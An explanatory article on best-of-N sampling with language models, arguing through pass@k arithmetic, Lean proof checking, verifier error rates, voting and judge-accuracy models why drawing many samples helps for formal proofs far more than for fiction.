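# Why searching through many samples works for mathematical proofs and works poorly for fiction

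## The argument and the ideas it uses

A language model is a program that writes text in response to a request. Its output depends partly on chance, so a person can send it the same request a thousand times, get a thousand different texts, and keep the best one. This method is best-of-many search, usually called best-of-N sampling in research papers. According to a familiar argument, it helps a lot with mathematical proofs and little with fiction, because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, but there is no comparable test for telling a good story from a dull one.

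If a model makes a thousand attempts at a theorem as formal proofs, written in a language exact enough for a program to check every step, nobody has to read them. Lean, the proof assistant most common in AI work, accepts or rejects each attempt, so the mathematician ends up with a proof that passed or knows that none did. *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026) timed Lean on 5,000 proofs of competition problems. One rented machine with eight processors checked about two proofs a second, or a thousand in about eight minutes, and three different ways of running Lean gave the same result on every proof. Checking new attempts from a model in training can take more computing power. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) needed 64 copies of Lean and about seven minutes to check a batch of 1,024, with a limit of one minute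 per attempt.

Now suppose the thousand texts are 3,000-word drafts of a short story. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) pooled 190 studies of reading speed and estimated that adults silently read English fiction at 260 words a minute. At that rate, reading every draft once takes 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks. The reader then has to compare recent drafts with ones remembered from weeks earlier, and a second reader may choose a different winner. Stopping after twenty drafts, reading only the first pages, or having another model grade them all would save time, but the shortcut would then limit how good the choice can be.

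### How a model gives a thousand different answers

A model handles text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its large vocabulary. One small open model used in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) has 100,278 tokens, which average just under five characters each on ordinary web text. The program then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process. A complete output drawn this way is called a sample.

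Each token, once drawn, becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next probabilities, so a single different word near the beginning can make two samples diverge. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, shows how small that first difference can be. The company sent a large open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It set the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters the draw, to zero, so that the program should always take the most probable token, but it still got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

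The cause in that case was rounding. Computer arithmetic gives slightly different sums when the order of addition changes, and the order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. Once the company kept the order constant, all thousand texts came out identical. People who want many different samples don't need that fix, and they set the temperature above zero so that the samples vary by chance.

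Best-of-many search adds a checker, which is a program, model or person that accepts, rejects or scores the samples. In the usual definition, given in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026), the search draws *N* samples *y*₁ to *y*ₙ independently from the model for a request *x*, computes a score *r*(*x*, *y*) for each, and returns the sample with the highest score. If the checker only accepts or rejects, the score is 1 or 0 and any accepted sample will do. Because the samples are independent, the thousandth attempt gains nothing from the failures of the other 999. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that the method leaves the model unchanged, so it needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

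### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument about proofs and fiction runs as follows.

1. The more samples a model draws, the likelier it is that a good one is among them.
2. The gain is real only if someone or something can pick the good one out.
3. Formal proofs have a check that is cheap, automatic and almost never wrong.
4. Literary quality has no such check.

So best-of-many search pays for proofs and stalls for fiction.

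The first two premises are about the search method in any subject. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, called its two parts coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, whether or not anyone can tell which. Precision, in their sense, is how often one can identify the correct samples in the collection. They observed that with unlimited samples, any model that gives every possible text some probability, however small, will reach perfect coverage. This is true but doesn't help in practice, because the budget limits the number of samples.

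Their title alludes to the old image of monkeys at typewriters who would produce the works of Shakespeare if given endless time. *The Infinite Monkeys Aren't Random Anymore*, an essay from Washington University in St. Louis, corrects this image for mathematics. A trained model keeps to continuations that resemble what mathematicians have written, while a monkey is equally likely to hit any key. Information theory gives a rough measure of the difference. If the monkey has 27 keys, for the letters and the space, each keystroke carries about 4.8 bits of information, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's estimate that a letter of printed English carries only about one bit once the reader knows what came before. A passage of 100 characters therefore has about 10¹⁴³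 possible strings, of which about 10³⁰ are plausible.

Zhong and colleagues also measured how well a language model predicted each next token in 925 stories from the online forum Reddit. On average, its uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among 13 equally likely tokens. Even so, 10³⁰ is far too many to expect a model to produce one particular page that was not in its training data. A search for a proof can succeed by finding any valid proof of the theorem, and there may be a great many. The same is true of good stories on a given subject. Premise 1 therefore depends on the total probability that the model assigns to good texts.

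Drawing more samples helps only if there is a way to pick out the good ones. Choosing at random from a thousand samples gives the same quality on average as drawing one, but takes a thousand times as much computation. A faulty checker may be worse than no checker, because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a bad text that the checker rates highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also describes this risk.

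Premise 3 claims that checking a proof takes few resources, needs no human labour and is reliable. Premise 4 is easier to satisfy than it looks, because it denies only that literary quality has a check with all of these merits. It would be true if judging stories were accurate but slow, or quick but unreliable. Extra samples bring smaller and smaller improvements in best-of-many search generally, including for proofs. For "stalls" in the conclusion to mark a real contrast, the selected story must stop improving while it is still well below the quality of the best draft sampled.

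### Wei's verifier's law

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, a short essay from July 2025 by the AI researcher Jason Wei, is the best-known recent statement of the idea behind the argument. Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" to mean that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some are harder to check than to do. Checking the facts in an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

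According to Wei, work done in advance can make a task easier to check, such as preparing an answer key for a mathematics contest or writing a good set of tests that any new program must pass.

From this he derives what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He adds the prediction that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. By "verifiable" he means that a task has five properties:

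- everyone agrees what good solutions are, which he labels "objective truth";
- checking a solution takes no more than a few seconds;
- many solutions can go through the check at the same time;
- the result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely, or in his words has low noise;
- it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem by how good they are.

Wei's law is about training, in which the checker's results are used to change the model so that its later samples improve. Best-of-many search uses the results only to choose among existing samples. The same checker can serve both purposes, and Wei's favourite example is close to search. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check, works on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. The aim is to find one good answer to the given problem,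 so the model doesn't need to do well on others.

Wei concedes that most standard AI tests don't allow solutions to be ranked, since each answer is either right or wrong. A search for a proof can work without ranking, because it ends at the first valid proof. But nearly every draft in a search for a good story will be a story of some kind, so the search depends entirely on ranking them.

Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, proposed a similar test, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted that November. A task suits training if one can start a new attempt at will, make many attempts, and reward the good ones. A model can start a new story at any time and write thousands of them, so under Karpathy's test the argument against fiction depends entirely on the difficulty of rewarding good stories.

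### Checkable, objective and cheap to check

Discussions of this subject often treat three properties as one. A quality is objective if its presence does not depend on who is judging. It is checkable if people have a procedure that detects it with few enough errors. It is easy to check if using that procedure on a sample takes little time and money compared with drawing the sample.

A quality can have one of these properties without the others. Whether the bison diet lengthens life is an objective question that a trial could settle, but the trial would be very expensive. The number of fish in the Atlantic at noon yesterday is also objective, but nobody can check it. Taste in stories may differ from reader to reader, but it is easy to check which of two drafts a particular editor prefers, because she can read both and say. If each draft has 3,000 words, the reading takes about 23 minutes.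 A program can count the adjectives in a thousand stories almost instantly, but the count may have no bearing on which of them anyone would want to read.

Research papers use "verifiable" in different senses. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026), a problem is verifiable if a set of correct answers exists, which leaves open whether anyone can recognise them. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) applies the word to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer exactly or by running it. An appendix to *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) first contrasts domains that have quick software tests with domains that need slow, expensive human graders. Its table then describes correctness in the hard domains as "undefined or subjective"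 and gives healthcare as an example. But whether a treatment helped a patient is hardly subjective, even if finding out may be slow and expensive.

How much better programs could help with fiction depends on which property is missing. If readers broadly agree about which stories are good, and the only obstacle is the 192 hours, then a program that learned to judge stories as they do would remove it, and the contrast with proofs would fade. If readers disagree because they want different things from a story, better programs would not produce a single best draft, although a search could still aim at the taste of one reader or one magazine. Quality may also become clear only slowly, for instance in whether people still reread a story thirty years later, which is too late to help anyone choose among drafts.

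Proofs can also be checked faster but less accurately. In the training runs of Milikic and colleagues, waiting for Lean took up about 40% of each step, so they trained other models to predict whether Lean would accept a proof. Two of these models combined matched Lean's results on 87.8% of 68,932 attempts and ran about four times as fast as their 64 copies of Lean. That can be accurate enough for training, where occasional errors do limited harm. Someone who wants to know whether a theorem is true would still have to run Lean, because the prediction is wrong about one time in eight.

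## How the chance of a good sample grows with the number of samples

Premise 1, that more samples make a good one likelier, rests on a short calculation. Suppose a model solves a given problem with probability *p* each time it tries. One sample then fails with probability 1 − *p*. Since the samples are independent, two samples both fail with probability (1 − *p*)², and *k* samples all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The probability that at least one is correct, which research papers write as pass@k, is therefore

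pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If each sample has a probability *p* of 0.001 of succeeding, the chance of at least one success is 9.5% with 100 samples, 63% with 1,000 and 99.3% with 5,000. Searches of 1,000 samples produce one success on average, but more than a third of them produce none. For any small *p*, the chance reaches 63% after about 1/*p* samples and 99.3% after about 5/*p*. If *p* is one in a million, 1,000 samples give a chance of only 0.1%.

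The same arithmetic holds for fiction. If a particular editor would publish one draft in a thousand, 5,000 drafts almost certainly include one she would publish, though she still has to find it.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, checked the assumption that samples are independent, using a small model's attempts at 500 mathematics problems in five runs of 256 samples per problem. The success rate on each problem varied between runs little more than chance would produce. Independent samples can still be alike. The 256 answers to a typical problem were about as varied as 13 equally common answers would be, and drafts of a story may also resemble one another.

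### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows *p* in advance, so researchers draw *N* samples for a problem, count the number *m* that are correct, and estimate from there. Putting *m*/*N* into the formula in place of *p* gives a figure that is too low on average. Brown and colleagues used an estimator from a 2021 paper by Mark Chen and colleagues on models that write code:

pass@k = 1 − (number of ways to choose *k* of the *N* − *m* wrong samples) ÷ (number of ways to choose *k* of all *N* samples)

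The fraction is the share of all possible groups of *k* samples that contain no correct one. Suppose there are ten samples, one of them is correct, and *k* is 5. Half of the groups of five include the correct sample, so the estimate is 50%. Putting 1/10 into the earlier formula gives 41%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true value. Averaging the estimates over all problems in a test gives coverage at *k* samples.

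### The Large Language Monkeys experiment

Brown and colleagues measured coverage in 2024 on five sets of problems.

| Task | Problems | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 128 grade-school word problems | The final answer matches the key |
| MATH | 128 harder word problems | The final answer matches the key |
| MiniF2F-MATH | 130 MATH problems restated in Lean | Lean accepts the proof |
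| CodeContests | 140 programming-contest problems | The program passes hidden tests |
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 real faults and requests from software projects | The change passes the project's tests |

The main models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, two open models from Meta with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The team drew 10,000 samples per problem from each model on the first four tasks. The software repairs involved more text than these models could take in, so for those the team used another open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, with a limit of 250 attempts per problem.

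Bay and Yearick calculated from the published data that the smaller Llama model solved about 27% of the MATH problems in one try. Its coverage was 82.9% with 100 samples and 98.44% (126 of 128 problems) with 10,000. The researchers needed the answer key to count these successes. Without a key, someone with a new problem must choose among conflicting answers.

Brown and colleagues tried three automatic ways of choosing an answer: taking the most common one, taking the one that a separately trained scoring model rated highest, and combining the two. The largest improvement between 100 and 10,000 samples was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Rare correct answers do not win a vote, and the scoring model did not reliably pick them out.

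When a program could check the samples, higher coverage meant more solved problems. DeepSeek's model solved 15.9% of the SWE-bench problems with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. With five attempts per problem, DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% with one attempt per problem for $39. On the Lean problems, the small Llama model with many samples solved more than GPT-4o did with one. The software tests were less reliable than Lean, since 34 of the 300 problems had tests that could give different results for the same repair.

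Smaller and older models also improved with more samples. Between one sample and 10,000, Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M, a very small research model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

Most of the measured curves roughly fitted the formula

*c* ≈ exp(*a*·*k*ᵇ)

where *c* is coverage, *k* is the number of samples, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted for each model and task. Both constants are negative, so *a*·*k*ᵇ shrinks towards zero as *k* grows and *c* approaches 1. The two MATH figures show how this works. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, −ln *c* fell from 0.188 to 0.016, a twelvefold drop for a hundredfold increase in samples, which makes *b* about −0.54. A curve through these two points would put coverage with one sample at 11%, well below the real 27%, so the formula is only a rough description. Brown and colleagues found that it fitted worst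 on the Lean problems.

Newer models have long surpassed these, and the benchmarks no longer separate strong models from weak ones. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported that even Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised open model slightly smaller than the small Llama, solved 64.5% of a different selection of 500 MATH problems in one try and 96.2% in 256. Extra samples still added a lot on harder problems, raising the model's score on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 7.4% to 53.3%.

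### How much of the coverage was guessing

Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Keep Guessing?* that many MATH answers are small whole numbers or other common values. They listed the most frequent answers in the MATH training problems and tried them in order on every test problem, without reading the question. A thousand guesses per problem solved 73% of the problems. The larger Llama model solved 97% with a thousand samples per problem, but ten of its samples followed by 990 guesses from the list solved 91%.

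All the Pythia models did worse than the list. Yona and colleagues read ten solutions in which the largest Pythia model had reached the right answer, and found wrong reasoning in nine. The 57% for Pythia-160M is therefore poor evidence that a tiny model can do competition mathematics given enough samples. The evidence for the Llama models is stronger. Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions to GSM8K problems in which the smaller Llama model had reached the right answer, and found sound reasoning in more than 90%.

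A search for formal proofs avoids this problem, because Lean checks the steps and there is no final answer to guess.

### Why the average rises so slowly

With 100 samples per problem, the small Llama model solved 82.9% of the MATH problems. If it had a 27% chance of solving every problem with one sample, 15 samples would have been enough to solve 99% of them. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explained the difference in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*. They plotted each of the 128 MATH problems for the Pythia models and found that the chance of solving a problem within *k* samples followed the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where *p* is the chance of solving it with one sample. The chance of failure on each problem therefore fell exponentially, but the average across problems fell far more slowly because *p* differs from problem to problem.

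The easy problems are solved within a few samples, so further gains have to come from problems with a progressively smaller *p*, the chance that a single sample succeeds. If the values of *p* are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that *k* samples all fail is exactly 1/(*k* + 1), which is 10% after nine samples and 1% after 99. By contrast, a single problem with *p* = 0.5 needs only seven samples to bring the chance of failure below 1%.

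Schaeffer and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If the density of problems near *p* = 0 behaves like *p*ᵅ⁻¹, then for large *k* the average shortfall shrinks as a power law, *k*⁻ᵅ. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. The even spread is the case α = 1. When α is smaller, more of the problems have a tiny *p*, so the shortfall shrinks more slowly.

If the share of unsolved problems falls exponentially, each halving takes the same number of extra samples, while if it follows a power law, each halving multiplies the number of samples by the same factor. The unsolved share of MATH fell from 17.1% to 1.56% between 100 and 10,000 samples, so each halving took nearly four times as many samples as the one before.

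The power law applies to collections of problems. If a mathematician wants to prove one theorem, her chance of success follows the exponential formula with that theorem's own *p*. But she doesn't know *p*, and after a thousand failed attempts she has good reason to think it is small.

### Problems that no realistic number of samples solves

Each of the eight Pythia models generated 1.4 million samples across the 140 CodeContests problems, and no sample passed the tests. Brown and colleagues suspected that the models had been trained on too little code.

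If 10,000 samples on one problem all fail, *p* is probably below 0.0003, but it isn't necessarily zero. It could be one in a hundred thousand or one in a trillion. A solution that needs ten separate ideas, each with a one-in-ten chance, has a *p* of one in ten billion, so a search for it would need billions of samples. In practice, coverage therefore levels off below 100% on any set that contains such problems.

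A better model can bring some of them within reach. Researchers disagree about whether the main method of training models for mathematics does this. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model draws several samples for each training problem, a program marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more probable.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one sample, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 samples. On AIME, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a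 trained model solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes solutions the model could already produce more likely and adds no new ones. However, training a small model on solutions written by a stronger one did increase the share of problems it could solve at every number of samples.

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) reports the same pattern with Lean as the checker, which rules out lucky guesses as the explanation. The trained model was clearly better than the original with up to 16 samples per theorem, but fell behind it as the number grew towards 512. Training had rarely raised the probability of the least likely correct proofs. Changing the reward to favour rare correct proofs improved results with many samples, but made them slightly worse with one or two.

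The training method explains much of this. It typically draws eight samples per problem. If even one is correct, *p* is probably high enough that 256 samples would almost certainly include a success, so further training on that problem cannot widen coverage, though it can still make the model's answers less varied. If all eight fail, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them with the usual algorithm. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to get round this by giving the model a few worked solutions from a teacher for problems at the edge of its ability. Coverage at 256 samples rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came from the teacher, so the result fits Yue and colleagues' account.

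Other replies challenge that account directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counted a sample as correct only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct, and found that trained models beat the original models at every number of samples. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection that some correct answers were guesses, and had read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems they checked, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The check was small, but it suggests that guessing is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

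Chen and colleagues tracked individual problems through training. The model learned to solve some problems that the original had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so total coverage fell. They also tried training only on problems where all eight samples had failed, using an algorithm that learns from failures as well as successes. This raised coverage at 256 samples above the original model's on the harder tests.

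The clearest case of new ability comes from an artificial task. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) taught a small model to shorten strings of symbols by applying fixed rules one at a time, then gave it problems whose step-by-step solutions were too long for the space allowed. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the problems on the two hardest levels in 1,024 samples. Afterwards, it solved some of them within 16 samples because it had learned to combine several steps into one. A similar experiment with a 4-billion-parameter language model and logic circuits had the same outcome. In both tasks, the models already knew every individual step, and the problems were hard only because the full solutions did not fit. A theorem may instead be hard because it needs an unfamiliar idea.

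*Primitives and Paths* (2026) suggests that the answer may depend on which skills the original model already has and how reliably it combines them. When the number of samples is fixed, whether training creates a solution or makes an existing one likelier also matters less than the dispute implies. If training raises *p* from one in a million to one in a hundred, Yue and colleagues could fairly say that the original model could already produce the solution, but the chance of finding it in a thousand samples rises from 0.1% to more than 99.9%.

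## How errors in checking limit the gain

Under Premise 2, a good sample is useful only if someone or something can pick it out. For tasks with right and wrong answers, a checker can pass a wrong sample (a false acceptance) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong samples that pass.

Suppose one sample in 1,000 is correct, and a checker accepts every correct sample and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 samples, the checker accepts all 100 correct ones and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only 9% of the accepted samples are correct. If the false acceptance rate were one in a million, the checker would accept the 100 correct samples and on average 0.1 wrong ones, so 99.9% of the accepted samples would be correct.

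The share of accepted samples that are correct depends as much on how rare correct samples are as on the checker. The table gives this share for checkers that never reject a correct sample.

| Correct samples | 1% of wrong samples pass | One wrong sample in a million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91.7% | 99.999% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.3% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 50% |

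The 1% checker does well on problems that the model solves one time in ten, but those problems don't require thousands of samples. On a problem that the model solves one time in 1,000, the checker still has some use, because it cuts 1,000 samples to about eleven, which is few enough for a person to read. A search that has to return one of those eleven without further checking will be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

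False rejections do less harm than false acceptances. If a checker never accepts a wrong sample but rejects nine out of ten correct ones, the search takes ten times as long and still ends with a correct answer. False rejections matter more when the checker also accepts some wrong samples. In the 1% example, rejecting nine out of ten correct samples would lower the share of accepted samples that are correct from 9% to 1%.

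### Why more samples cannot raise the ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derived an exact formula for this situation. Let *p* be the chance that a sample is correct, *τ* the share of correct samples that the checker accepts, and *f* the false acceptance rate. A sample is then both correct and accepted with probability *a* = *τp*, and accepted at all with probability *s* = *a* + *f*(1 − *p*). If the search draws *N* samples and returns one of the accepted ones at random, it succeeds with probability

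*S* = (*a*/*s*) × [1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ]

The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one sample passes, and it approaches 1 as *N* grows. The search's success rate therefore approaches a ceiling of *a*/*s*, which does not depend on *N*. In the example with a 1% false acceptance rate, the search succeeds 6.1% of the time with 100 samples and 9.1% of the time with either 1,000 or a million.

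Checking errors have little effect when there are few samples. Iyengar proved that the loss from false acceptances is at most *N* × *f*, where *N* is the number of samples and *f* is the rate of false acceptances. For 1,000 samples and a rate of one in a million, the limit is a tenth of a percentage point.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures how much checking errors limit the gain on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests, and other researchers later wrote much more thorough ones. The paper counts a program as accepted if it passes the original tests, and as correct only if it passes the thorough ones. One accepted program was supposed to pick the positive numbers out of a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the original tests contained only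 whole numbers.

Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For many of these models, the share of accepted programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on its first attempt. Drawing more samples cannot bring such a model up to GPT-4o's level. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests, so better tests would raise the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach.

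Iyengar found that a wrong program from a stronger model is more likely to pass the tests than one from a weaker model. A smaller share of the stronger model's passing programs are wrong, but only because it writes so many more correct ones.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making if a wrong program does damage. They gave one point for a correct program, nothing if no program passed, and a penalty if an accepted program was wrong. With a penalty of four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models, even without counting the cost of computing. The tasks that still have no passing program after the first few attempts are the hard ones, and the first program to pass on them is more often wrong. With lower penalties, the best limit was much higher for some models. The team named proof checkers as the exception, because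 these checkers do not accept wrong proofs.

### Setting a higher pass mark

Many checkers give a score instead of a verdict, so it may seem that raising the pass mark would solve the problem. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out when it does. Let *t* be how many times likelier a correct sample is than a wrong one to get one of the very highest scores. With unlimited samples, the chance of returning a correct answer is

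*tp* / (*tp* + 1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.001 and *t* = 100, the limit is again 9%. It reaches 100% only if some correct samples score higher than every wrong one. The limit doesn't depend on how well the checker separates ordinary samples, because a large search returns only samples with extreme scores.

Accuracy with few samples may not predict accuracy with many. On one school mathematics problem, Dorner and colleagues found two checkers that gave the same accuracy with few samples but very different accuracy with many. They also proved that, in general, accuracy with few samples is compatible with both no further improvement and eventual perfect accuracy.

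A checker can do more damage if it acts before the samples are finished. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) used trained scoring models to rate partial solutions, so that the program could drop the weak ones and continue the rest. They counted a problem as solved if any finished solution was correct. On GSM8K, one kind of guided search was more than 20 percentage points ahead of plain sampling when each produced one solution, but behind when each produced 16. On MATH, another kind was about 20 points behind plain sampling when each produced 32. In 77% to 89% of the failures they analysed, at some step the scoring model ranked a promising partial solution too low to be kept.

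### Votes and second opinions

When there is no checker, people often take the most common answer. Bay and Yearick explained why adding samples eventually stops helping. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 30% of its samples and the same wrong answer in 40%. A vote among thousands of samples will almost never be right. If the percentages were swapped, it would almost always be right. With more samples, voting's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct, and the vote usually settles within a few dozen samples. On MATH, Iyengar put this limit at about 43% for the small Llama model, less than half its coverage with 10,000 samples.

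Asking several different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense and future events. Taking 25 samples instead of one did not consistently improve results, nor did pooling the models or weighting answers by stated confidence. Even when shown random strings of characters and told to choose A, B, C or D, some pairs of models chose the same letter noticeably more often than expected by chance.

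*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports a better result on problems with many possible answers. Agreement among different models selected correct answers more reliably than a vote among one model's samples, by up to 20 percentage points on AIME problems, though mistakes shared by all the models still limit the gain. The kind of question probably explains part of the difference. Two models that both get a yes-or-no question wrong must give the same answer, whereas their wrong answers to a contest problem can differ. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues, however, considered yes-or-no questions the easiest case for voting.

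Neither kind of vote is possible for stories, because no two drafts are the same. A search can still have several judges read each draft, or have one judge read it several times. Whether this helps depends on whether the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose a judge accepts a correct answer 90% of the time and a wrong one 8% of the time, and one answer in ten is correct. With one reading of each answer, 56% of the accepted answers are correct. If every wrong answer has the same 8% chance of passing on each reading, a majority of many readings will reject them all. If instead one wrong answer in ten passes 80% of the time and the rest never pass, the average is still 8%, but a majority of many readings will accept all the wrong answers that usually pass. The share of accepted answers that are correct then falls from 56% to 53%.

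Iyengar's general condition is that extra readings lower the ceiling if they multiply false acceptances by more than they multiply true ones. Real judge models met this condition on a set of MATH problems, where a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight judges, but not on a set of hard science questions.

### Dividing a budget between sampling and checking

*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes coverage from identifiability, which is whether a good sample can be recognised from the available evidence. The paper proves that one does not imply the other. In its example, every possible answer is good except one, and no evidence shows which one is bad. Nearly all samples are then good, but drawing more of them does not help identify the bad answer.

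Repeated comparisons can make up for a weak signal. If a judge picks the better of two samples with probability ½ + *e*, a majority of *r* independent comparisons picks the wrong one with probability at most exp(−2*re*²). By this bound, a judge that is right 75% of the time needs 37 comparisons to bring the chance of a mistake below 1%. A judge that is right 55% of the time needs about 920. The bound assumes that errors are independent, which may not be true when the same judge compares the same pair again.

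Their experiments show that imperfect selection can work well on a small scale. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, OpenAI's small model GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks with one attempt. With eight attempts, at least one was correct on 79.0% of the tasks, and judge models picked a correct one on 76.4%, which is more than three quarters of the possible gain. The conditions were favourable, with only eight candidates and a model that could already solve most of the tasks. With another model, giving the judges more information about the software raised their share of the possible gain from 24% to 40% on the same candidates.

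How much to spend on judging therefore depends on the judge and the task. Iyengar compared fixed rules, such as always using the strongest model or always asking more judges, with a method that first measures error rates on a small set of solved problems. This method came within 0.8 percentage points of the best possible division on each of five allocation problems, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points on one of them.

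### When quality comes in degrees

For stories, a judge has to rank the drafts, and a simple model shows what its errors cost. Give each draft a number for its true quality, and assume that these numbers follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with standard deviation *σ*. The judge gives each draft a score, and *ρ* is the correlation between score and quality, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. If the search keeps the draft with the highest score, then

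expected gain = *ρ* × *σ* × E[max of *N*]

The gain is the improvement over a draft picked at random. E[max of *N*] is the average value of the largest of *N* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000, so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

The formula holds because part of any high score is luck. The winning draft's score is on average E[max of *N*] standard deviations above the mean score, but its quality is on average only *ρ* times as many standard deviations above the mean quality.

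Researchers usually report a judge's pairwise accuracy, *a*, which is how often it prefers the same one of two texts as the readers it is tested against. In this model, accuracy converts to correlation by

*ρ* = sin(π(*a* − 0.5))

with the angle in radians. The judge ranks a pair correctly when the difference in scores has the same sign as the difference in quality, and two normal quantities with correlation *ρ* have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(*ρ*)/π. Solving for *ρ* gives the formula. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, and 75% to about 0.71.

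The table gives the expected gain in standard deviations of quality.

| Pairwise accuracy | *ρ* | 10 drafts | 100 drafts | 1,000 drafts | 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 1.09 | 1.77 | 2.29 | 2.72 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 1.46 | 2.38 | 3.08 | 3.66 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 | 3.85 |

If a judge picks the better of two drafts 60% of the time, using it to choose one draft from 1,000 improves quality by one standard deviation on average, so the average winner is better than about 84% of the drafts. A perfect judge would gain slightly more by choosing from four drafts. A judge that is right 75% of the time gains about as much from 1,000 drafts as a perfect judge would from 55.

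The gain depends as much on the spread *σ* as on the judge's accuracy. If a model writes nearly the same story every time, *σ* is small and even a perfect judge adds little.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- A single number can express a story's quality, and the readers in question agree on it.
- Quality and score are jointly normal, so the judge is as reliable among the best drafts as among average ones.
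- The drafts are independent samples from one model for one request.
- The pairs used to measure accuracy are like the drafts in the search.

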